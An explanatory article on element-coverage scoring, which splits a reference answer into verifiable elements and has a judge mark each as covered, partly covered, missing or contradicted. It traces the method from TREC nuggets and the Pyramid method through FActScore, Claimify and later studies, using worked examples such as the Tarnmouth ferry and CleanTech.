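# Element-coverage scoring: checking whether a model's claims cover the verifiable elements of a reference answer

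## What is element-coverage scoring, and where does it come from?

Element-coverage scoring grades a written answer for completeness. The grader starts with a reference answer, which someone has written or approved in advance as a model of a complete answer, and breaks it into small pieces of information called elements. For each element that evidence could confirm or refute, a judge decides whether the answer under test contains it. The judge is usually a large language model but can be a person. Researchers use methods of this family mostly on long free-text answers, where a single mark of right or wrong gives very little information.

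### Precision and recall

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the ferry in Tarnmouth, an invented town, stopped running and why. The chatbot replies, "The Tarnmouth ferry stopped running in March 2019. It had carried passengers across the estuary since 1931." Both sentences are true, but the response leaves out why the ferry stopped, which was half of the question.

Precision and recall measure this response's correctness and completeness separately. Precision is the share of the response's claims that are correct. A claim is a single statement that a reader can understand and check on its own. The response makes two claims and both are correct, so its precision is 100%. Recall is the share of the information expected in a good answer that the response includes. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) defines precision over the claims in the response and recall over a set of reference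 facts, so one can change without the other. If the chatbot had stopped after its first sentence, precision would have stayed at 100% while recall fell.

To calculate recall, the grader needs a reference answer, which might read: "The Tarnmouth ferry, which had run since 1931, stopped in March 2019. A new road bridge had significantly cut its passenger numbers, and the county council had ended its subsidy. It was a sad loss for the town." Grading then takes four steps: split, set aside, judge and score.

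1. Split the reference answer into elements, each written as a full sentence. Here there are five: the starting year, the closing date, the effect of the bridge, the end of the subsidy and the sad loss.
2. Set aside the elements that are not verifiable, meaning that no evidence could show them true or false. The sad loss goes, and four elements remain.
3. Judge each remaining element against the response's claims. The starting year and the closing date are covered; the bridge and the subsidy are missing.
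4. Score the response by dividing:

coverage score = covered verifiable elements ÷ all verifiable elements

The result is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Many schemes add a third verdict, "partly covered". They differ in how much credit they give it and in whether they weight some elements more than others.

### From nuggets to atomic facts

Information-retrieval researchers were grading answers in much this way two decades ago. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had concentrated on questions with short factual answers, which an assessor could mark right or wrong. A response to a question such as "What is mold?" or "Who is Colin Powell?" can contain part of a good definition, so it can't always be marked that way. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 such questions.

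For each question, an assessor read the systems' responses and a definition written by the question's author, then listed "information nuggets". A nugget was a fact that the assessor could judge as either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor picked out the vital nuggets, those a good definition must contain, and then marked which nuggets appeared in each response. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the list had six nuggets, three of them vital: his acting, his accident, and his treatment. One system's response mentioned his acting and the show-jumping accident but not his treatment. The pilot calculated recall over vital nuggets only, so the response's recall was 2/3.

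Precision was harder to measure than recall because it requires a count of everything a response contains, and assessors found that listing all of it was unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", where it is unclear how many facts to count. Recall alone was not enough, since a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning the whole document collection. The pilot therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. A response was allowed 100 characters for each nugget it contained, and text beyond that total lowered its score. The final formula treated recall as five times as important as precision.

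NIST brought the method to the TREC 2003 question-answering track. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2003), that was the first year of significant participation in definition questions. The assessor writes a list of nuggets once and then marks every system against it. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) call this list an answer key.

In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau applied a similar unit to summaries. In their Pyramid method, annotators read several human-written summaries of the same documents and mark the "summary content units" in them, which are pieces of meaning that writers may word differently. Each unit is weighted by how many of the writers included it, whereas in TREC a single assessor decided which nuggets were vital. The units form a pyramid, with a few widely shared ones at the top and many that only one writer included at the bottom. A new summary is scored by the total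 weight of the units it contains.

By 2023, language models could write a fluent biography of almost anyone, but they often mixed true and false statements in the same sentence, and researchers wanted to measure how much was true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke these biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, similar to the Pyramid method's content units. A biography's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source, here Wikipedia, supports. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts each. Listing the contents of a response, which the TREC assessors had not managed to do, was now practical because a language model drafted each list and human annotators only had to revise it.

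FActScore measures precision, and Min and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this. A model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that opens by calling her queen and covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's accession, but omits how she got back into the line of succession and came to the throne. They recommend reporting the score together with the rate of refusals and the average number of facts per response. Those figures would show when a model writes very little, but not which facts are missing.

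### The return of recall

Measuring recall requires someone to list what a response should contain, while measuring precision requires only a source to check claims against. This may be partly why factuality research stayed with precision for a while. Jafari and colleagues describe an early workaround by Wei and colleagues (2024), which divides the number of supported claims by a target, the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues object that this target depends on how the models under test behave. Because the target is only a count, a response could also reach it with trivia.

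The older answer-key approach returned in the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) used a language model for both of the 2003 assessor's tasks, writing the nuggets and then marking them in each answer. The track's organisers chose 301 logged Bing queries that call for many-sided answers. For the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", the model's nuggets include "African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans" and "African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves".

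*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study, shows the verdicts for one answer to that query. The model judge labelled the nugget about selling slaves "support", the nugget about wars "not support", and a nugget about exchanging slaves for firearms "partial support". The 2003 pilot had allowed only yes or no. The study also drops the length penalty and measures only recall, leaving other qualities, such as whether citations support the answer, to separate evaluations.

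### The flag example

The element-level procedure comes from fact-checking. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) studies the first stage of pipelines like FActScore's, in which a language model extracts claims from a text so that a later stage can verify each one. Anything the extractor drops goes unchecked. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Claimify*, gives an example from a passage on Argentina, where a simple extraction prompt kept the 25.5% monthly inflation rate but lost the statement that inflation was causing severe economic hardship. Metropolitansky and Larson, both at Microsoft Research, wanted to measure such losses, partly to test their own extractor, Claimify.

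They require the extracted claims to capture all the verifiable information in the source text without explicitly including unverifiable information. Earlier evaluations mostly tested whether a method correctly recognised that a sentence contains a factual claim. A method passes that test if it extracts at least one claim from such a sentence, whatever the claim is.

Their example is the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." Method A extracts the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Method B extracts the claims that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. A sentence-level check rates the two methods equally because both found something factual in the sentence, even though Method A omits both numbers and includes "iconic", which no evidence can confirm or refute.

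An element-level check distinguishes the two methods. The sentence has two verifiable elements, the 50 stars and the 13 stripes, and one unverifiable element, that the flag is iconic. Under the coverage formula, Method B scores 2 out of 2 and Method A scores 0 out of 2, though a judge with a "partly covered" label might give Method A some credit for "numerous". Outside invented examples, all four claim extractors that Metropolitansky and Larson compared had lower recall when it was measured by element than by sentence.

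They automated the check with two prompts to a language model. The model first lists the elements of a sentence and labels each as verifiable or not. The second prompt contains those elements and the extracted claims, and the model decides whether the claims cover each element.

### From source sentence to reference answer

Metropolitansky and Larson compare the extracted claims with the sentence the extractor took them from, not with a reference answer. Their sentences came from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. Coverage here measures how faithfully the extractor's claims reproduce a sentence, so a sentence that is false or irrelevant to the question can still get perfect coverage.

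Grading a response uses the same steps on different texts. The elements come from the reference answer, and the claims come from the response of the model being tested.

| Method | Text that the grader splits and scores | What the grader compares it with | What a low score indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (Min and colleagues) | The response | A knowledge source such as Wikipedia | The response contains unsupported facts |
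| Extraction check (Metropolitansky and Larson) | The source sentence | Claims extracted from that sentence | The extractor dropped information |
| Coverage of a reference answer | The reference answer | Claims extracted from the response | The response left information out |

Whether the judge splits the answer or the reference matters a good deal. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges answers that contained only half of what the reference contained. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of these half-answers as partial when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, and 87% when it split the reference instead. The test favours the second design somewhat, because Zhang made the half-answers by cutting lists of reference answers in two, and a judge that goes through the reference piece by piece is checking for almost exactly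 that kind of omission. The first design misses omissions because it checks only the claims the answer makes. Every claim in the Tarnmouth response would pass, and a list of those claims would not show that the bridge is missing.

The judge still sees only the claims that an extractor takes from the response, so the extractor's mistakes now count against the model under test. If the chatbot had mentioned the bridge but the extractor had missed it, the judge would have marked the bridge as missing. Some researchers, including Jafari and colleagues, avoid this by having the judge look for each reference fact in the response itself.

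Matching also becomes harder, because a reference answer and a response have different authors, who may word the same point differently, whereas claims extracted from a sentence tend to repeat its words. Pradeep and colleagues stress that the judge has to match meanings, and that a nugget can be present in an answer that shares no words with it.

A response can also contradict the reference, for instance by giving 2018 as the year the ferry stopped. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) uses a grading scheme that allows for this. The judge identifies the claims in an expert's answer that are necessary to answer the question, looks for them in the generated answer, and grades that answer complete (2 points), partial (1) or incorrect (0). The study measures only recall against the experts' answers because those answers are terse. A longer response will often contain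 correct statements that a terse reference lacks, and a precision score would count them as errors.

The coverage formula does not penalize unverifiable content, so calling the end of the ferry a sad loss neither raises nor lowers a response's score. Metropolitansky and Larson, by contrast, count it as a fault when an extractor explicitly includes an opinion. The "precision" column in their results gives the share of captured elements that are verifiable, not the share of claims that are true.

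Finally, the score's denominator is the number of elements in the reference answer. If the reference answer had omitted the council's subsidy, the same two sentences about the Tarnmouth ferry would have scored 2 out of 3.

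## How is a reference answer broken into elements?

The choice of elements partly determines a model's score. The most detailed published instructions for listing them are in a prompt that Metropolitansky and Larson wrote to split single sentences from a chatbot's answers. A grader can also apply it to a reference answer, one sentence at a time.

### The element-extraction prompt

A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, receives a question, an excerpt from the answer and the sentence to split. The excerpt is there for context, and in the experiments it went back five sentences. The model then writes out five steps:

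1. Copy the sentence exactly.
2. Resolve references. If the sentence contains a word such as "this" or "her", the model uses the context to work out what it refers to.
3. Restate the sentence in other words, with the references filled in and no information removed.
4. Check whether the sentence is about what someone said, found or did.
5. List every element, including any that the wording only implies, and label each as containing verifiable information or not.

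Steps 2 and 3 make each element readable on its own. The Tarnmouth reference answer says that a new bridge had cut "its" passenger numbers. An element with that wording wouldn't make clear whose numbers fell, so it should name the Tarnmouth ferry. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate implied elements with the phrase "experts like John", which implies that John is an expert. The model leaves out elements about citations.

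Step 4 applies the Statements and Actions Rule. If a sentence has the form "John reported X", the element must be that John reported X, not X itself. The report can be true even if X is false. For example, John may well have highlighted transparent communication as a critical part of a project where it hardly mattered. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, a business publication reports that one company's success with a green product line led its competitors, two of them named, to invest in better packaging and renewable energy. All six verifiable elements listed in the example begin with the publication reporting something, so a fact-checker would look for the report to verify them.

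Under this rule, if the Tarnmouth answer had read, "A council review found that the bridge had cut passenger numbers," the element would be about the review, and a response that blamed the bridge without mentioning the review would cover only part of it. A writer who cares only about the bridge should therefore leave the review out of the reference answer. In a companion prompt, which tests whether a claim follows from a sentence, Metropolitansky and Larson make exceptions for attributions to an unidentified source, such as a bare citation number, and for statements that the answer's writer attributes to themselves. The extraction prompt does not include these exceptions.

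### Seven elements from one sentence

The other worked example will serve for the next steps of the method too. An earlier sentence has introduced Jane Smith as someone who uses partnerships to improve sustainability. The sentence to split says, in paraphrase, that many notable sustainability leaders, Smith among them, do not work directly for a corporation. It adds that her organisation, CleanTech, has powerful partnerships with technology companies, for example MiniMax, to significantly improve waste management, and that this demonstrates the power of collaboration. The only reference to resolve is "Smith", which becomes "Jane Smith", and the rule on reported statements does not apply. The example lists seven elements:

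| | Element | Does it contain verifiable information? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane Smith is an example of a notable sustainability leader. | Yes, apart from "notable" |
| 2 | Jane Smith does not work directly for a corporation. | Yes |
| 3 | Jane Smith has an organisation called CleanTech. | Yes |
| 4 | CleanTech has powerful partnerships with technology companies to significantly improve waste management. | Yes, apart from "powerful" and "significantly" |
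| 5 | MiniMax is a technology company. | Yes |
| 6 | CleanTech has a partnership with MiniMax to significantly improve waste management. | Yes, apart from "significantly" |
| 7 | CleanTech demonstrates the power of collaboration. | No, it is an interpretation |

Six of the seven elements contain verifiable information. An element stays on the list if any part of it can be checked, and the judge later ignores words such as "notable", which evidence can't settle. Element 5 is implied, since the sentence mentions MiniMax only as an example of a technology company.

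The example has two weaknesses. The original sentence says that *many* notable sustainability leaders do not work directly for a corporation. The restatement mentions only Smith, despite the instruction to remove nothing, and none of the elements includes the wider statement. The prompt for Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's claim extractor, contains a nearly identical sentence. Its restatement keeps the point about many leaders, but none of the six claims that follow includes it. Those claims correspond to elements 1 to 6, except that they omit "notable", "powerful" and "significantly".

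The elements also overlap. Elements 5 and 6 contain most of element 4, so a single partnership affects three of the six elements. A response saying that Jane Smith is a sustainability leader, works for no corporation and has an organisation called CleanTech covers three of the six verifiable elements, or 50%. If elements 4, 5 and 6 were merged, it would cover three of four, or 75%. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by requiring the pieces of a text to be mutually exclusive and, together, to cover everything in it. The CleanTech list meets neither requirement.

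### Nuggets and exam criteria

AutoNuggetizer, the system that Pradeep and colleagues used for the TREC 2024 track, builds its list of nuggets from documents because it has no reference answer to split. A human assessor or another model has already judged these documents to be at least related to the query. GPT-4o starts with an empty list and updates it as it reads more passages. The list may hold at most 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, with no redundancy and the most important first. The model then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the system sorts the list and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay nuggets and, less often, some vital ones.

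The word limit rules out elements like those in the business-publication example, one of which needs 24 words to include its source and context. The list is also a selection, because it is capped at 20 elements. Metropolitansky and Larson's prompt has no cap or ranking, so both passing remarks and main points in the reference answer become elements.

On 20 queries, NIST assessors wrote an average of 13.7 nuggets per query by hand, while AutoNuggetizer generated 18.7. The assessors labelled 59% of their nuggets vital, compared with 70% for AutoNuggetizer. Writing a list took an assessor roughly two and a half hours. On another 36 queries, the assessors edited a machine draft of 30 nuggets, which took about an hour per query and left an average of 14.1.

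Two sample lists for the query about African rulers and the triangle trade show how much a score can depend on how the content is divided into nuggets. The automatic list has one nugget for capturing slaves and selling them to Europeans, and the answer earned full credit for it. The edited list has a general nugget for selling slaves and three specific ones for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. The same answer earned the general nugget but missed the other three. A model judged the first list and a person judged the second, so the division into nuggets is not the only difference, but an answer that mentions only "slaves" could hardly have earned the three specific nuggets from any judge.

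*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses official exam answers, which are closer to a reference answer than a collection of documents is. Its written questions come from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, whose examiners publish the answers they expect. A Portuguese-language model, Sabiá-4, turned each expected answer into a list of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. One question is what ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, does in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that it provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The model turned this into three criteria, which are whether the response says that ATP provides energy for the process, whether it mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and whether it names actin and myosin.

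A response that meets the first and third criteria scores 2 out of 3, or 6.67 on the exam's ten-point scale. If actin and myosin were separate criteria, the same response would score 3 out of 4, or 7.5. If the whole expected answer were one criterion, it would score 0. The third criterion is looser than an element, because a response can meet it by naming the two proteins in any context. An element has to be a full sentence, so it would link the proteins to the cross-bridges between them.

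### How finely to split

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that splitting claims has no clear endpoint, so a rule of always splitting as far as possible would not settle such cases. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state. The California claim can be split further, for instance into the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has a ban of some kind, and that California exists. They therefore left how finely claims are split out of their criteria for good claims. They also note that earlier studies had not found that finer claims consistently improve fact-checking.

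The three extra pieces would inflate coverage scores. A response that mentions only California's plastic bag ban covers one of the two state-level elements, or 50%. If the extra pieces were counted as elements, the same response would cover four of five, or 80%.

This problem often comes up with lists of names. Suppose the Tarnmouth reference answer also named the ferry's three boats, the *Heron*, the *Plover* and the *Curlew*. As before, the chatbot's response covers two of the other four verifiable elements. The table shows the response's score if it also names none, two or all three of the boats. A partly covered element gets no credit.

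| Boats named in the response | The list is one element | Each boat is an element | Each boat is worth a third of an element |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Two | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% | 2⅔ ÷ 5 = 53% |
| All three | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |

Splitting the list gives partial credit for naming some of the boats, which seems fair, but it also makes the boats count three times as much as the closing date. The method in the last column gives partial credit without the extra weight.

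Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect of this kind of split on real grading criteria. They mainly used HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations that graders score against criteria written by physicians. Some criteria bundle several requirements under "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same responses again.

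As predicted, splitting the two kinds of bundle had opposite effects. In the affected conversations, splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points, since a response could now earn part of the credit. Splitting the "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and the grading model, because a response that met one requirement out of three now earned a third of the points instead of all of them. Over the whole benchmark, scores changed by at most 6 points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same when they all had the same grader. On a second medical benchmark, the effects were under one point. On a third, where many of the "at least one of" bundles were penalties, splitting raised scores slightly.

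These were grading criteria, but the same arithmetic applies to elements of a reference answer. How finely the grader splits matters more to someone who reads a score of 60% as "covers 60% of what it should" than to someone who only wants to know which of two models covers more. Dixit and Hosseini also caution that a change in score does not prove the original bundle wrong, because its author may have meant "at least one of".

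Splitting a list joined by "or" can change its meaning. An example sentence in Claimify's prompt says that companies must spend 2% of their profits on carbon credits, renewable energy projects or reforestation. The example keeps this as one claim. Splitting it into three would create requirements that do not exist. Practice varies for lists joined by "and". Metropolitansky and Larson's business-publication example has a separate element for each combination of company and investment, while Choi and colleagues, in an example about prostate cancer, keep two tests together in the claim that they were more accurate predictors.

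A response's score can also depend on whether dates and conditions are separate elements. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares how existing methods split a short text saying that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding overseas departments. One method produces two sentences and another produces four smaller facts. If the text were a reference answer, a response that gave the location, population and year but not the exclusion would score 1 out of 2 against the two sentences and 3 out of 4 against the four facts.

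Their own method keeps the population figure and its conditions together, so that nobody checks the figure without its date. It counts each condition separately in the score, which means a condition can be counted twice. Suppose a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. The method may extract one fact for each trophy, both with "played for Corinthians" attached, which makes four units for three pieces of information. They merge the duplicates before scoring, and found that this brought the scores closer to human scores.

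Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) argue in *LongRecall* that the reference and the response should be split at the same level of detail so that recall is consistent. When the reference is an itemised list, they treat each entry as one fact. When people have already divided it into sentences or clauses, they divide the response the same way. They suggest having a language model split both only when the reference is plain text without such divisions. Whatever level a grader chooses, every model should be scored against the same list of elements. Metropolitansky and Larson similarly used a single set of elements for each sentence to compare claim extractors.

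### Errors in the split

Metropolitansky and Larson checked their extraction prompt by hand on 80 randomly chosen sentences. They asked whether every element was a complete declarative sentence, whether each followed from the source sentence and its context, whether the elements together captured all the information in the source sentence, and whether the verifiability labels were right. The output met all four criteria for 76 of the 80 sentences (95%).

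The other four sentences failed in three different ways:

- **Incomplete sentences.** The source was a bullet point in a list of ways to improve public health literacy. The model produced four fragments along the lines of "providing information that people can understand". Each should have ended by saying that this is a way to improve health literacy.
- **A belief turned into a fact.** The source said that special relativity arose from Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed. One element stated the constant speed of light as a fact of physics, without Einstein. This is the error that the rule on reported statements should prevent, though "recognition" is a hard case, since people normally recognise only what is true.
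- **Omissions.** A passage about Google said that its policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects had led to popular products such as Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. The elements stated that the policy had led to popular products and that each of the three was popular, but not that the policy had led to those three. In another case, the elements left out the statement that virtual reality technology is a digital world.

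The audit covers only 80 sentences, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%. It also judges sentences rather than whole answers. If each sentence in a ten-sentence reference answer has an independent 5% chance of being split badly, the answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad split. The four questions don't check for overlap, so the repeated partnership in the CleanTech list would pass, though the missing statement about many leaders arguably would not. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

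In some sentences that passed, the model also extracted elements that came only from a neighbouring sentence. For example, one passage introduced the Nyishi tribe as a group in Arunachal Pradesh, India, and its next sentence described their culture and language. From that second sentence, the model extracted an element saying where the tribe lives. The passage supported this element, but only in the previous sentence. Most of the claim extractors had not covered it, and Metropolitansky and Larson considered it unfair to penalise them for that. They suggest telling the model not to create elements based solely on neighbouring sentences. Someone splitting a whole reference answer would have a different problem, because the tribe's location would probably appear twice, once from each sentence, and count double unless the grader removed the duplicate.

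Other splitters also often lose connections like the one between Google's policy and Gmail. For *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE, Wei and colleagues' fact-checking method, had extracted from model answers. About 13% of the facts were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 relations per answer, such as one event causing another, while extracting an average of 24.5 facts.

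If a reference answer loses a condition in this way, a response that predicts outright that the gold price will fall could get full credit. The researchers added a stage in which three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and a model then repairs them. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete facts the annotators had identified and 85% of the missing ones. They also raised many false alarms, which the researchers accepted because rewriting a sound fact rarely makes it worse.

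## How does the judge decide that an element is covered, partly covered or missing?

Once the grader has a list of elements, the judge looks for each one in the response. A response rarely repeats the wording of the reference answer, so the judge needs rules for paraphrases, implications and near misses. Metropolitansky and Larson published their rules in a second prompt for comparing the elements of a sentence with the claims extracted from it.

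### The coverage prompt

GPT-4o also serves as the judge. It receives the question, an excerpt for context, a numbered list of claims and a numbered list of elements. It copies out each element, compares it with the claims and prints either "fully covered by C" or "not fully covered by C", where C is the whole list of claims. An element counts as covered if the claims explicitly state or strongly imply it. If a note marks part of an element as unverifiable, the judge ignores that part.

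The judge may not use outside knowledge. Suppose the element is that politicians like John frequently discuss the economy, and the only relevant claim is that John does. Even if the judge knows that John is a politician, the element is not fully covered, because no claim includes that fact. A reported statement must also stay attributed to its speaker, as in the extraction prompt.

One of the prompt's two worked examples is about the fashion industry. One element in it is that, according to a business publication, the success of MiniCorp's eco-friendly scarves inspired its competitors to invest in sustainable packaging. This element is not fully covered because the closest claim, that the publication reported MiniCorp inspired its competitors to invest, leaves out the scarves. A similar element about one competitor, TurboCorp, is also not fully covered. Three claims together contain most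 of it, but only one mentions the publication and none mentions the scarves.

When a claim is more specific than an element, the judge has to decide whether the question and the excerpt justify the extra detail. In the same example, the element is that the story highlights the ripple effect of sustainable business practices, and the claim adds "in the fashion industry". The extra detail is justified because the question is about fashion, so the element is fully covered.

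This rule needs care when the claims come from a response and the elements from a reference answer. Suppose the chatbot had said that the Tarnmouth ferry stopped on 14 March 2019. The reference answer gives only the month and contains nothing that justifies the extra detail. A judge that applied the rule literally might not count the closing date as covered, even though a ferry that stopped on 14 March stopped in March. The rule makes more sense when the detail narrows the statement. If the bridge cut the ferry's *weekend* passenger numbers, its total numbers may not have fallen. A grader could instead use the simpler rule that a more specific claim covers an element if the element follows from it.

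In both worked examples, the judge gives its verdict only after naming what the claims fail to state or strongly imply. The numbered instructions don't mention this step, so the judge has to pick it up from the examples. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so a gap it has already named can influence its verdict, but an explanation added afterwards cannot. Pradeep and colleagues, by contrast, tell their judge to return only a list of labels, without explanations.

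Several claims can cover an element together, but only if the element follows from them. Metropolitansky and Larson found that their judge sometimes got this wrong. From the claims that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical, it concluded that music can stimulate the release of dopamine. But music might release only other brain chemicals. Ardestani and colleagues use a separate prompt for such cases, in which the model picks either the best single claim or the smallest set of claims that together entail the reference fact. They found that a reference fact rarely needed more than three claims.

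### The verdicts on the CleanTech example

The prompt's other worked example uses the seven CleanTech elements from the previous section. The judge compares them with four claims:

1. Jane is a sustainability leader.
2. Jane does not work directly for a corporation.
3. CleanTech partners with technology companies to improve waste management.
4. CleanTech partners with MiniMax.

| | Element, shortened | What the claims contain | Verdict in the prompt |
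|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane Smith is a notable sustainability leader. | Claim 1 states it, apart from "notable". | Fully covered |
| 2 | She does not work directly for a corporation. | Claim 2 states it. | Fully covered |
| 3 | She has an organisation called CleanTech. | No claim connects her with CleanTech. | Not fully covered |
| 4 | CleanTech has powerful partnerships with technology companies to significantly improve waste management. | Claim 3 states it, apart from "powerful" and "significantly". | Fully covered |
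| 5 | MiniMax is a technology company. | No claim says what MiniMax is. | Not fully covered |
| 6 | CleanTech has a partnership with MiniMax to significantly improve waste management. | Claim 4 states the partnership but not its purpose. | Not fully covered |
| 7 | CleanTech demonstrates the power of collaboration. | Claim 3 strongly implies it. | Fully covered, by implication |

Element 7 is an interpretation and does not count towards the score. The claims therefore cover three of the six verifiable elements, or 50%.

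The printed reasoning for element 3 contradicts its verdict. The judge first notes, correctly, that no claim identifies CleanTech as Jane's organisation. It then writes that "Nothing" is lacking and that the claims explicitly state the element, but concludes that the element is not fully covered. The reasoning for element 2 contains the same words, so this is probably a copying mistake. Although the verdict is right, anyone who reuses the prompt should correct the line, because a model learns how to reason from worked examples and this one shows a judge finding nothing missing but still marking the element as not fully covered.

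Element 5 is harder to judge than the prompt's reasoning suggests. The judge considers only claim 4, but claims 3 and 4 together hint that MiniMax is a technology company. They don't establish it, because CleanTech could also have other kinds of partners. The dopamine example has the same gap.

Metropolitansky and Larson say the prompt also has the judge label coverage as explicit or implicit, but its printed instructions call for only the two verdicts. The only sign of the label is in the verdict on element 7, where the judge writes that full coverage "is implied". They need the distinction because they penalize an extractor for stating an interpretation explicitly, but not for claims that only imply it, since the implication may be unintentional. For verifiable elements, explicit and implicit coverage count equally.

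The label therefore has no effect on a coverage score once the grader has set aside the unverifiable elements. It could still help someone check the verdicts by hand. The prompt doesn't define how strong an implication has to be, so verdicts that rest on implication are a sensible place to look for mistakes.

### What "partly covered" means

The verdict "not fully covered" doesn't distinguish an element that a response half states from one it never mentions. The three-way scale that does comes from nugget evaluation. In the prompt by Pradeep and colleagues, the judge labels a nugget "support" if the answer fully captures it, "partial support" if it partially captures it, and "not support" if it doesn't capture it at all. The prompt gives no examples and sets no threshold for how much of a nugget an answer must capture to earn a label.

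A more exact definition would count an element as partly covered when the response states or strongly implies some of its verifiable content, omits the rest or leaves it vague, and does not contradict the element. Of the three CleanTech elements that were not fully covered, element 6 fits this definition best. It contains two pieces of information, that CleanTech has a partnership with MiniMax and that the partnership is meant to improve waste management. Claim 4 includes only the first.

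Elements 3 and 5 would probably be missing. The claims mention both Jane and CleanTech, but element 3 adds only the connection between them, which no claim includes. Likewise, element 5 adds only what kind of company MiniMax is, and the claims leave that out too. A lenient judge might call either element partly covered because the right names appear in the claims, but that would reward a response for mentioning a subject without including the relevant information about it.

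Splitting the reference answer into smaller elements can prevent some cases of partial coverage. If the partnership with MiniMax and its purpose were separate elements, one would be covered and the other missing. Finer splitting does not help when the response is vague. For example, the answer about African rulers earned only partial support for the nugget about firearms because it says that rulers were driven by the economic benefits they received in exchange, which is the right idea but less precise than "firearms".

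A judge with only two verdicts has to mark a partly covered element as either covered or uncovered. Ardestani and colleagues, who use these two verdicts, describe two answers on which human annotators and model judges disagreed. One correctly gave the location of a town called Pittston but omitted Luzerne County, which the reference included. The other dealt thoroughly with communicating value conflicts but left out the basis of one's ideals, and the reference required both. The annotators accepted both answers as matches, and the model judges rejected them. Both answers would be partly covered under the definition above.

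A third verdict would describe these answers better, but judges would then have to draw two boundaries instead of one. Pradeep and colleagues had NIST assessors and GPT-4o judge answers to 36 queries against the same human-edited nuggets. The assessors chose "partial support" in 6.6% of their verdicts, and GPT-4o chose it in 18.7%. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that their prompt may have caused this difference, which is plausible because the prompt gives little guidance on the middle label.

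### Two, three or four verdicts

Neither scale distinguishes a response that omits an element from one that gets it wrong. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth verdict to separate the two. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. A model judge compares each answer with a list of checks, which serve as the elements, and labels each check "meets", "partially meets", "missing" or "contradicts".

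The judge's prompt includes an example check that requires the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*. An answer of only "a Daviesia species" partially meets the check because it gives the right genus but no species. An answer of *Bossiaea ensata* contradicts the check because it gives the wrong genus. The table shows how the same answers would be scored on the other scales.

| What the response says about the plant | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Four verdicts |
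|---|---|---|---|
| It is *Daviesia longifolia*. | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| It is a *Daviesia* species. | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| It is *Bossiaea ensata*. | Not covered | Missing | Contradicted |
| Nothing | Not covered | Missing | Missing |

The prompt gives a similar example about numbers. If an engine's displacement should be 269 cubic inches, "around 270" meets the check because the rounding misleads nobody, "between 250 and 300" partially meets it, and "340" contradicts it. The judge should use "contradicts" only for errors that a knowledgeable reader would consider material.

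The fourth verdict, contradicted, can distinguish models that meet a similar share of checks. In GAMUT, GPT-4o met 29.7% of the checks and the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B met 27.3%, so they would score almost the same on a two-way scale. But Qwen3-VL 8B contradicted 11.5% of the checks, while GPT-4o contradicted 3.4%.

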